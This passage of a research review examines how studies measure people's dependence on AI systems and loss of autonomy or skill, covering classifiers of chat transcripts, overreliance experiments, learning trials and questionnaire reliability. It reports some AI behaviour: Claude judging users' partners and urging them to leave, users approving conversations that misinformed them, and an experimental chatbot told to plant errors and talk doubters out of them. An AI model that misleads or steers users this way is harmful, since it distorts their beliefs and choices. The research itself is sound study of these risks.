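| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates differ widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5 percent of those on health or on society and culture. For software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of all conversations, the rate was below 1 percent. A problem is therefore much more likely in Nora's message to her sister than in her spreadsheets.

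The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If severe reality distortion potential occurred at random across conversations, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have a 54 percent chance of at least one such conversation that year. These conversations are probably concentrated among far fewer people, but the number can't be determined from this study because it didn't follow individuals.

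To check Claude Opus 4.5's ratings, one person labeled 50 conversations on all seven measures, giving 350 ratings. The model's ratings matched the person's exactly in 74 percent of cases and were within one level in 96 percent. Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". With only one human rater, there is also no way to tell how often two people would have agreed.

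Fifty conversations are far too few to test the rates of rare events. If the classifier wrongly called 1 in every 2,000 harmless conversations severe, these errors would account for about two-thirds of the 1 in 1,300 rate it reported for reality distortion. The method also missed cases, because the first model removed about 12 percent of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on some measure. The differences between topics are large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates are not reliable. The researchers describe their method as giving a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

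### Approval of risky conversations

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers applied their classifier to more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held for all three kinds of distortion and within every topic, so thumbs-down ratings for broken code can't explain the difference.

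One explanation is that people enjoy agreement and firm answers whether or not these are good for them. Another is that many of these conversations did help, and the classifier flagged them only because the user had asked for a lot of direction. People who choose to rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

Users gave below-average ratings when they appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice. This is unsurprising, because the researchers identified such cases largely by looking for expressions of regret. More worryingly, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, gave more thumbs up than average. If the classifier was right about them, they were often pleased with conversations that had left them misinformed.

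### From potential to loss

The researchers use the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what she does next. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows. That creates the potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor uses that power for the patient's benefit. Similarly, Nora might ask for a complete reply to her sister. The transcript would be the same whether she read the reply and wrote something different, or sent it word for word because it said exactly what she had been trying to say.

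Some users returned to the conversation and described what had happened. The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of actual action distortion in about 1 in 5,600. Some users had sent messages drafted by Claude and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. But they had only a handful of confirmed examples to test this part of the classifier on, so false alarms are also possible.

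Much of this evidence is also self-report. The classifier detects regret when users express it, and severe dependency when they write something like "I can't get through my day without you". A reserved person with the same problem would get a lower rating. People write these messages for their own purposes and not to answer a researcher, which is an advantage, but transcripts still depend on what people notice and choose to say.

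Even a confirmed distortion would not be a loss of autonomy in the sense of declining ability. The study defines disempowerment by what happens to a person in a situation and separates this from the person's capacities. Nora could send a message that sounds false and still be able to write a good one by herself a few days later. The measured rise in disempowerment potential between late 2024 and late 2025 doesn't show that anyone's judgment declined either, because the users who gave feedback may have changed.

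The researchers recommend interviews, analysis of several conversations per user, and randomized trials. To link transcripts to loss of autonomy, a study could have volunteers write down their view of a personal dilemma and what matters to them in it before they consult an assistant. It could randomly assign them to an assistant that gives verdicts or one that lays out considerations. Researchers would record what each person did, ask a month later whether they still stood by it, and give them a new dilemma to think through alone. If people whose conversations the classifier rated as high potential more often regretted their choices or struggled with the new dilemma, its ratings would be useful as a warning sign.

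*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) covers part of this comparison. It analyzed logs from a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that flattered them, challenged them or did neither. People asked for judgments and decisions at rates of 5.4 percent with the flattering chatbot, 5.5 percent with the challenging one and 4.4 percent with the one that did neither. An assistant's behavior can therefore affect how often people ask it to judge for them. The analysis did not cover whether they became worse at judging for themselves.

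### Copying, scrolling and switching windows

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did with a chatbot's answers, which chat logs usually leave out. They gave 77 people from two universities three tasks: ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarizing a 700-word science article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. Participants had 15 minutes for each task and did a separate ranking without AI for comparison.

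The chatbot gave a wrong ranking, put 11 errors into the summary and offered 20 false travel facts, and it defended these errors if challenged. The researchers measured overreliance in the summary and trip tasks by the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's final answer. For the ranking task, they compared performance with and without the chatbot. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and switching between windows. Software cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. Of 154 groups, 54 passed the researchers' checks, and 18 of those were associated with high or low overreliance.

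| Behavior | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs, with no editing | One to three a minute, sometimes followed by editing |
| Early scrolling | Summary and trip | Not found | Reading through the task page near the start |
| Switching windows | Ranking | Three or four switches in ten seconds, checking the chatbot's answer for each item | Reading the answer once, then ranking a series of items |
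| Scrolling while editing | Summary | Quick scrolling to an obvious spot, then copying or pasting a long passage | Moving to a particular place and making small changes |
| Pausing | Ranking | A long pause, then a follow-up question to the chatbot | Not found |

The link between pausing and high overreliance is unexpected, because stopping to question an answer looks like careful thought. Some of these participants had noticed a problem, asked the chatbot about it and let it persuade them. One wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me". But the researchers had told this chatbot to stand by its errors. An ordinary assistant might have admitted the mistake, and then the same pause and question would have reduced overreliance.

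Participants' descriptions of how they worked often matched the recordings. People with low overreliance described starting from their own outline. One participant with high overreliance described pasting in the article, giving the summary a "rough review" and finding it "basically consistent with the article". This participant was frank about the method but misjudged the summary, much as in the study by Fernandes and colleagues.

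These patterns cannot yet be used to test individuals. Each appeared in only one or two of the tasks, and the one about pausing came from nine people. Because the stretches of recording overlapped, the same minute of one person's behavior could count many times. Pasting more text also brings in more planted errors almost automatically, which partly explains the result for copying. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for a predictive model and that a tight deadline can produce the same behavior. Someone who pastes six passages in a minute may be copying blindly or assembling material they checked the day before.

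### The dispute over first-person authority

Angela, a participant in Beacock and colleagues' study, had lost a parent, felt estranged from friends and family, and worked several jobs. She called her chatbot her advisor and her "big sister", and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Participants with unpredictable lives like hers reported the largest gains in agency. *Who's in Charge?* found more potential for distortion in conversations with vulnerable users, and one troubling pattern it identified was Claude judging users' partners and telling users to leave them. Nobody has compared Angela's account with her transcripts, but a similar story could count as empowerment in the first study and as a risk in the second.

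On one view, Angela's account should carry great weight. If autonomy consists partly in endorsing one's choices, and she stands by her decision to leave, a stranger who calls it inauthentic is claiming to know her values better than she does. *Who's in Charge?* concedes much of this. It defines distortion relative to the user's values, says transcripts usually don't reveal those values, and accepts that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering. Letting experts overrule people about whether they chose freely is also dangerous, because the experts could then restrict almost any choice in the name of autonomy.

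The opposing view is that the influence may have produced the endorsement. If a chatbot wrongly persuaded Angela that her partner was manipulating her, her approval of leaving would be sincere, but it would not be evidence that the chatbot was right. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) similarly argues that having the final choice over an AI-written text does not by itself give someone control over the action the text carries out.

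Experiments suggest that people often don't know what influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. But people sometimes notice when they are being influenced. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants whose AI advice drew on their personal context felt more influenced than others did, and they did change their rankings more. Noticing the influence didn't seem to help them resist it. They may have been unable to, or they may have thought the advice was good.

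Taken far enough, the skeptical view would rule out everyone's reports of their own autonomy, because parents, friends and books also shape people's judgment. A more reasonable test is whether a person still endorses the influence once she knows about it. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) used a version of this test. After participants had talked to a companion chatbot for a month, interviewers gradually revealed how it worked to see how that changed participants' views of who had been steering the conversation.

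Cheng and colleagues came closer to such a test with general-purpose assistants. They recruited 52 Americans who regularly asked ChatGPT or Claude about personal matters, and analyzed about 140,000 of their messages. A classifier distinguished requests for a verdict, such as "What should my fitness goals be?", from requests for help in thinking, such as some ways to identify fitness goals. Participants first said which kinds of request they made most. Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most frequent kind. When one kind of verdict-seeking was among a person's top three, they left it out or ranked it near the bottom 49 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for requests for help in thinking.

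After seeing the analysis, 23 participants said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and 4 said less than they would like. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Participants had been poor at reporting what they asked for, but once they saw the record, they could still say whether they approved of it.

The participants' reactions need some caution because they were responding to an AI's description of them. In an open question, 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate, although the classifier's labels had differed from those of each of two human experts on more than a quarter of the test messages. The overall proportions could still have been about right, since errors in individual messages may cancel out. The tool also described verdict-seeking as "Tell me what to think or do", an unflattering label that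 may have affected how participants reacted. People who ask for a verdict also don't necessarily follow it.

Nora is the best source on whether she felt pressured when she wrote to her sister and whether she stands by the message. She is less reliable on how often she asks the assistant to decide for her, and less reliable still on what she would have decided without it. A high score on an autonomy scale therefore supports the claim that she feels free, but it is poor evidence that she still forms her own judgments.

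### The privacy cost

Comparing what people say about their autonomy with what they do requires reading their conversations, and the most informative ones are often the most private. The conversations in *Who's in Charge?* included accounts of abuse and thoughts of suicide. The researchers limited the intrusion by having AI models read the main sample and show them only ratings and summaries of groups of conversations. A person still had to read some conversations to check the classifier, so the researchers used ones that users had shared by giving feedback.

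Cheng and colleagues gave participants more control. Their tool sent the messages to Google's Gemini model for labeling and didn't store them. Participants then received a file of labels and dates, without any text, which they could inspect before deciding whether to share it. They still had to trust the tool and Google with the full text. The researchers couldn't read the messages to check whether a surprising label was correct. Only 52 of the 139 people who qualified finished the study, so selection bias is a concern here too.

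A follow-up study would intrude more on privacy, since researchers would have to link conversations to a known person and keep that link for months. Records of scrolling and pasting can leave out what was written, but they require someone to monitor a person's screen continuously. If Nora's employer did either, she might stop asking her assistant about anything personal, which would reduce the autonomy the employer was trying to protect. Nora could at least refuse, but her sister, whose message Nora pasted into the chat, would have no say.

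## Performance when the assistant is taken away

An employer could find out what an employee can do alone, without reading any of their conversations, by giving them a task with the assistant switched off. Questionnaires are a poor substitute. Dagnino and colleagues report that studies of cognitive overreliance point to weaker skills and worse performance when AI is unavailable, but this evidence comes largely from questionnaires.

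### The removal test

In a removal test, researchers measure how well someone does a task with the assistant and without it, then repeat both measurements later. They also test people who didn't use the assistant in the meantime. Suppose Nora summarizes consultation responses, and graders who don't know whether she had help score her work out of 100:

| | With the assistant | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
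| At the start | 82 | 60 | 22 |
| Six months later | 90 | 52 | 38 |

The gap between her assisted and unassisted scores has grown by 16 points to 38, but half of that increase comes from her higher assisted score. She may have learned to write better requests, or the company may have released a better model. If her assisted score had risen to 98 and her unassisted score had stayed at 60, the gap would also be 38, even though she performed no worse without the assistant.

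Only the fall from 60 to 52 could be lost ability, and even that might have another cause, such as a harder set of documents. The comparison group shows how much scores would have changed anyway:

| Change in the comparison group | Change in Nora's unassisted score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | −8 | 0 |
| −3 | −8 | −5 |
| +4 | −8 | −12 |

In the first row, everyone's scores fell equally, so nothing suggests that the assistant lowered Nora's score. In the last row, the others improved, perhaps because they had seen this kind of test before, which psychologists call a practice effect. It would have hidden a third of Nora's loss if researchers had looked only at her scores. The subtraction works better for group averages than for Nora alone because one person's score also varies from day to day.

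If researchers randomly assign people to use AI or not, they can skip the baseline measurement, because the groups start out equal on average. Many trials do this. But if the AI users score lower at the end, the scores alone don't show whether they lost skill or gained less than the other group.

### Skills that people never gained

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a worry in medical education called never-skilling, in which trainees rely on AI from the start and never develop a skill. The best-known classroom trial of this kind of harm is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which gave GPT-4 to students at a Turkish high school in fall 2023. Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students solved practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam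 with very similar problems.

During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had a chat interface much like ChatGPT, or a tutor version that the researchers had supplied with solutions and instructed to give hints instead of answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, contains the figures behind these estimated scores out of 100:

| Help during practice | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
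|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4 chat | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

In the paper's headline result, students with ordinary chat did 17 percent worse on the exam, a difference of 5.4 points. GPT-4 got only 51 percent of practice problems right when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", a message students often sent. But Bastani and colleagues think that students did worse mainly because they used it as a crutch, not because its mistakes misled them. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, and students could copy from it just as easily. The exam came straight after practice, so students had hardly any time to lose a skill and did worse because they had learned less from the practice than their classmates.

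Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger effect among 52 programmers in a trial for Anthropic. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports average scores of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the others. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 implied by those averages.

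The groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out the causes themselves. Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and more motivated people may have chosen to ask conceptual questions.

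AI access can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes studying blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and writing an essay on it. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited generative AI. On a test without AI immediately afterward, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and the essays they wrote unaided were clearer and more relevant. AI access also led to more rule-breaking on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

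These results probably differ in large part because AI replaced different kinds of work. The Turkish students were supposed to practice solving problems, and GPT-4 could do that for them. The undergraduates had to understand a new topic, and they most often used AI to explain concepts. Those with access to AI spent 12 percent less time writing and 10 percent more time reading and searching for information.

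None of these trials can show what happens to people who learn with AI for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' usage data cover far more people than experiments do, but mostly show people using abilities they already have, not forming new ones. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site that does not enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to two international contests where proctors prohibit AI. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds admit programmers who use AI to supplement their practice and exclude those who use it as a replacement. If so, the contestants' results could look reassuring even if many other users of the site had learned very little.

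### Measured learning and perceived learning

In all three learning trials, researchers also asked participants about their own learning or performance:

| Trial | Unassisted results with AI access, compared with no access | What participants thought |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GPT-4 chat | 5.4 points lower | They had done no worse and learned no less |
| Mathematics, GPT-4 tutor | About the same | They had done better |
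| Programming library | 15 to 17 points lower | The AI group rated its learning lower than the other group did |
| Unfamiliar topic | 6.7 points higher, then 5.1 | Students with AI estimated its effect about right, and students without it expected too large a gain |

Students in the mathematics trial were too optimistic, as many people are about their performance while using AI, but the programmers noticed at least the direction of the difference. Some in the AI group said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. One likely reason is that the difference was larger in the programming trial, at 0.74 standard deviations compared with about 0.19 in the mathematics trial. Answering after a difficult quiz may also have helped the programmers, though the mathematics students answered after an exam too.

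The undergraduates' accuracy is encouraging, because they had to imagine how they would have scored without AI. But only their average estimate was accurate, and none of these comparisons shows that a student who learned little would know it.

### Skills that people already had

Most evidence about losing an established skill comes from medicine and involves software quite unlike a conversational assistant. During a colonoscopy, an AI system can mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent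 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

Unassisted performance fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error that puts the fall between 1.6 and 10.5 points. As with Nora's fall from 60 to 52, something other than the assistant could explain this if there was no comparison group. The endoscopists may have seen different kinds of patients in the second period, or detection may vary with the season.

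Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting decline in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the percentage of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

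| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases for either group. For the inexperienced endoscopists, the last phase came an average of 17 months after the first. They should have improved with that much practice, so a loss caused by AI could have canceled out part of the gain. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which a comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI would have helped solve.

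Another difference between the studies is that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once people stop using AI. The results also may not conflict, because a modest decline would fit both. The odds of detection after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the earlier odds in Poland (margin of error 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 times for the experienced Norwegians (0.76 to 1.12).

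Training with AI may affect independent performance differently from introducing AI after training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, evaluated the later independent work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better-quality work. Six people is too few to rule out never-skilling, in which trainees who rely on AI fail to develop the skill themselves, but the result is a reason not to assume it happens.

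### Giving up sooner

People can do worse without an assistant because they stop trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults for three randomized experiments and separated wrong answers from skipped problems. Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

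| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first (305 people) | AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| | No AI | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| Fractions, second (585 people) | AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| Reading (168 people) | AI | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 90% |

The last column, which is calculated from the other two, shows that people who had used AI skipped more problems and also solved fewer of those they attempted, so skipping explains only part of the difference.

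The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone in the AI group could pass that check by asking GPT-5. Together with an attention check, this removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the AI group, so those left in the group without AI were probably better at fractions than those left in the AI group. The second experiment instead used a pretest that everyone took without AI. The difference in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

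In the second experiment, people with access to AI reported how they had used it. The 61 percent who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, and those who said they hadn't used it solved 89 percent. All three groups had done about equally well on the pretest. Chat logs supported the reports of not using AI, since 31 of those 37 people had sent no messages. Answers to one question about what people had just done therefore gave some indication of how they would perform alone. This doesn't show that asking for answers caused the lower scores, because less motivated people may have been more likely both to ask for answers and to give up.

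The group without AI had just solved a series of similar problems by hand, so they were better prepared for the last three. The AI group wouldn't have forgotten how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so it is unknown whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Researchers could distinguish a temporary drop from a lasting one by withholding the assistant for a week and testing people every day.

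### Limits of the removal test

A fall in unassisted performance isn't always a problem, because it is sensible to give up some skills. Researchers have to decide which skills still matter before they choose tasks. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because programmers can easily correct syntax mistakes with AI or a web search. They kept questions on reading and debugging code, which people need in order to check what AI has written. People can reasonably disagree about such choices. Liu and colleagues argue that students who never master fractions can't go on to algebra, even though fractions seem easy to leave to a calculator.

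Motivation is harder to test than ability. If Nora's employer asks her to write a summary unaided, she will probably try hard and may do well. On an ordinary day, she might open the assistant before reading the first page. A good score would show that her ability is intact, but not that she has stopped using it. Researchers could instead leave the assistant available and record how long she works before turning to it, though asking for help early might just be efficient.

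Practice from repeated testing can also hide a loss of skill, and a comparison group corrects for this only if it takes the tests equally often. Researchers should use new documents each time and give them to the groups in different orders, so that higher scores on an easy set aren't mistaken for improvement.

The test also needs tasks that someone can score. Contractor and Reyes had people and AI models grade essays on qualities such as style and accuracy. Nora's briefings could be graded the same way, but her message to her sister could be graded for little beyond style.

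The removal test also can't measure whether people can stop using an assistant by choice, because the researchers take it away. Lena, who keeps failing to give up her chatbot, might write an excellent report without it. Ravi might write code much more slowly without his assistant but have no trouble ignoring it all weekend.

### Planned abstinence and service outages

Researchers could test whether people can stop using an assistant by randomly assigning regular users to go without it for two weeks or carry on as usual. They would record assistant use, mood, sleep and work each day. Before the start, participants would say whether they wanted to cut down and how hard they expected stopping to be. If people who reported a strong need for the assistant lapsed no more often than others, their answers would be weak evidence about their ability to stop.

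Researchers would need logs from every assistant a person uses, because promises to abstain are unreliable. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the second pilot, which had stricter warnings, about 25 percent did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to confirm that participants followed the rules.

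Those lapses don't show that the programmers were unable to stop, because they were doing paid tasks and AI was a quick way to finish. A lapse is better evidence of lost freedom when it goes against what the person wanted. If Ravi opens his assistant on the second day because a client needs a repair, he has changed his mind for a good reason. If Lena wants to stay away, has nothing urgent to do and opens the chatbot anyway, she has more of a problem. Researchers would therefore have to ask about the reasons for each lapse soon after it happened. They could also let people keep using AI for work while giving it up for personal matters.

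Volunteers for such a study may also be unusually confident that they can stop. A service outage avoids this problem because it affects everyone who uses the service, including people who would never agree to abstain. Suppose the heavy users among customer service staff normally close ten cases in an afternoon but close six during an outage, while light users go from ten to nine. The heavy users' output falls by three more cases than the light users' does, which suggests that heavy users function worse without the assistant, at least for one afternoon.

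Before calling this dependence, researchers would have to rule out other explanations. If the heavy users closed three extra cases the following day, they may have saved the harder ones until the service returned. They might also have switched to another company's assistant, in which case the outage removed less help than it seemed to. A sudden failure in the middle of a task is also more disruptive than a planned day without AI, so the same people might do much better with a week's notice.

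An outage forces people to stop using their assistant, but what they do in the hours after it ends can be informative. Someone who had wanted to use her assistant less could take the interruption as a chance to stay away. If she went back within minutes, researchers could ask whether she had needed it for something or had returned without meaning to.

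## Detecting change in one person over time

To find out whether a person is losing autonomy, researchers have to measure them more than once and decide whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. A questionnaire can separate heavy users from light ones quite well and still be poor at detecting change within one person.

### Differences between people and changes within one

A dependence scale might have a variance of 100, with 70 coming from lasting differences between people, 10 from real changes in each person's dependence over time, and 20 from noise, such as a misread item or a bad mood. Its reliability would be (70 + 10) / 100 = 0.80, which most researchers would accept. But lasting differences between people don't contribute to the variation in one person's scores over time. Of the remaining 30 units of variance, only 10 reflect real change, so two-thirds of that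 variation is noise.

Dang and Ma (2026), in *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough*, simulated surveys of 500 to 10,000 people. They used a common statistical model that tests whether a person who is higher than usual on one measure later becomes higher or lower than usual on another. When lasting differences between people made up 90 percent of the variation, the model often failed to detect even relatively large effects, especially with only three rounds of the survey. Adding rounds helped, but a large sample alone didn't solve the problem. A study that finds no change within people may therefore have had little chance of detecting any.

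### The reliable change index

Psychologists use the reliable change index to judge whether one person's score has moved by more than measurement error. If the standard deviation is 10 and retest reliability is 0.80, the calculation is:

standard error of one score = 10 × √(1 − 0.80) = 4.47

standard error of a difference = √2 × 4.47 = 6.32

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × 6.32 = 12.4

The formula includes √2 because both scores contain error, and 1.96 is the multiple that covers 95 percent of chance differences. The index is the person's change divided by 6.32. If Nora goes from 50 to 60, her index is 1.58. This is below 1.96, so measurement error alone could explain the rise.

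Noise largely cancels out in an average. If 100 people in Nora's department all changed by the same amount, a rise of about 1.2 points in their average would be enough to detect the change. Her employer could then correctly report that the department had become more dependent, but could not identify any individual who had.

A threshold of 12.4 points also misses many real changes. If Nora's dependence truly rose by 8 points, her score would have only about a one in four chance of crossing it. And 5 percent of people who haven't changed will cross it in one direction or the other, which would mean 20 false alarms in a workforce of 400 if no one had changed.

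People selected for high scores tend to score closer to the average when retested, even if their reliance on AI hasn't changed. With a reliability of 0.80, people who score 20 points above average will on average score only 16 points above it the next time. If they took a course on using AI less between the two tests, this drop would look like an effect of the course.

### What retests of the AI scales show

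The best-documented retest of LLM-D12, the scale of practical and social dependency on language models, comes from Turkey. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, gave a translation to 387 people and retested 55 of them after one week. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) retested a 13-item scale on how people verify AI output and reflect on it. The researchers behind *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* waited four weeks and retested 100 people. With these figures and the one for Goh's scale, anyone can calculate how far a person would have to move:

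| Scale | Retest reliability | Smallest reliable change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish LLM-D12, after one week | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, after one week | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, after two weeks | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| GAI Dependence Scale, after four weeks | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | 0.85 | 1.1 |

The Turkish figure is imprecise because few people took the retest. With its margin of error, it could be between 0.53 and 0.81, so the smallest reliable change could be between 1.2 and 1.9 standard deviations.

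Scores on the instrumental subscale of LLM-D12 run from 6 to 36. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 16 on this subscale in a Spanish sample, with a standard deviation of roughly 6.5. If the Turkish reliability also holds in Spain, a change must be about 10 points to count as reliable. An average user could therefore show a reliable fall only by strongly disagreeing with all six items.

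Most of these figures are correlations, which can hide a shift that affects everyone. If all 55 people in the Turkish retest had scored five points higher the second time, the correlation would have been the same. The study of the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale also measured absolute agreement, which falls when everyone's scores shift. It was 0.70 after one week, the same as the correlation, so a general shift is unlikely in that study.

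A retest interval of one to four weeks is short compared with the months or years over which someone might lose a skill. People may remember their earlier answers after a week, which makes a scale look more stable than it is.

### Translations and invariance over time

A retest shows whether scores are stable, but researchers also need to know whether the scores mean the same thing each time. This property is called invariance over time, and Dang and Ma describe three levels of it. Configural invariance means that the items form the same factors on each occasion. Metric invariance means that the strength of each item's relationship to its factor stays the same. Scalar invariance also requires that people with the same underlying dependence give the same answers, on average, on each occasion. Dang and Ma reviewed 186 studies of change within people and found that researchers reported invariance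 over time much less consistently than sample size or reliability.

Scalar invariance may not be an absolute requirement, since researchers can sometimes justify a comparison in other ways. Testing for it also cannot detect every change in how a person answers. If that change raises the answers to all the items together, in the same pattern as a real rise in dependence, no analysis of the answers alone can distinguish the two.

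The AI scales have better evidence for comparing groups than for tracking one person. Hossain and Nawmi found scalar invariance across groups of students, but that doesn't show that a student reads the items the same way a year later. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) describes a similar scale that hasn't been tested even for invariance across groups. Its developers say nobody should use it to grade students or evaluate an individual's academic performance.

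Scores from different translations of the LLM-D12 may not be comparable. Tran and colleagues gave the Spanish version to 386 people and found an acceptable fit on one index (a comparative fit index of 0.91) but a poor fit on another. They compared their results with those from the British and Arabic versions but did not formally test for invariance. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues dropped an item that worked badly in Turkish, so totals from the Turkish version aren't directly comparable with the others. Liebherr, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2026) present a German version in *Development and Validation of the German Version of the Large Language Model*.

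Other translations had less preparation. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* used a Chinese version of an AI dependence scale without an independent back-translation or a pilot study. The paper acknowledges that the translated items may not mean quite the same as the originals.

### Sensitivity to change and prediction

A scale is sensitive to change if its scores change when the thing it measures changes. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* describes a five-week experiment from 2024 in which some participants had to use an AI assistant for social and emotional conversations every day. They became more attached to it, but their self-reported dependence did not rise measurably. Either five weeks was too short to make people dependent, or the scale missed a change. Researchers could find out by testing the scale when other evidence shows that dependence has changed,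 such as before and after successful treatment for people who couldn't stop using a chatbot.

One year later, 114 of the participants completed another survey. Those who had reported stronger motives for using AI in 2024 tended to report more problematic use in 2025, with a correlation of 0.55. This helps show who may be at risk, but the researchers measured problematic use only in 2025, so they can't tell whether it had increased for anyone. They also left out the items on unsuccessful attempts to cut down and on irritability without access, because another scale in the survey covered similar ground. Those two items are among the most closely related to whether a person is free to stop. The people who dropped out were on average younger and more impulsive, and more of them had reported a mental-health condition.

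A longer study still needs to measure a relevant outcome. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI* looked at work engagement and AI dependence, measuring dependence with eight items adapted from a smartphone addiction scale. Even a strong link between those items and engagement would not show that they can predict a loss of autonomy, because an employee can be very engaged in work she can no longer do without AI.

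The paper on the GAI Dependence Scale uses "predictive validity" in a weak sense, for correlations with people's intention to keep using AI, which the researchers apparently measured in the same survey rather than later. The subscale for negative consequences did not correlate significantly with that intention.

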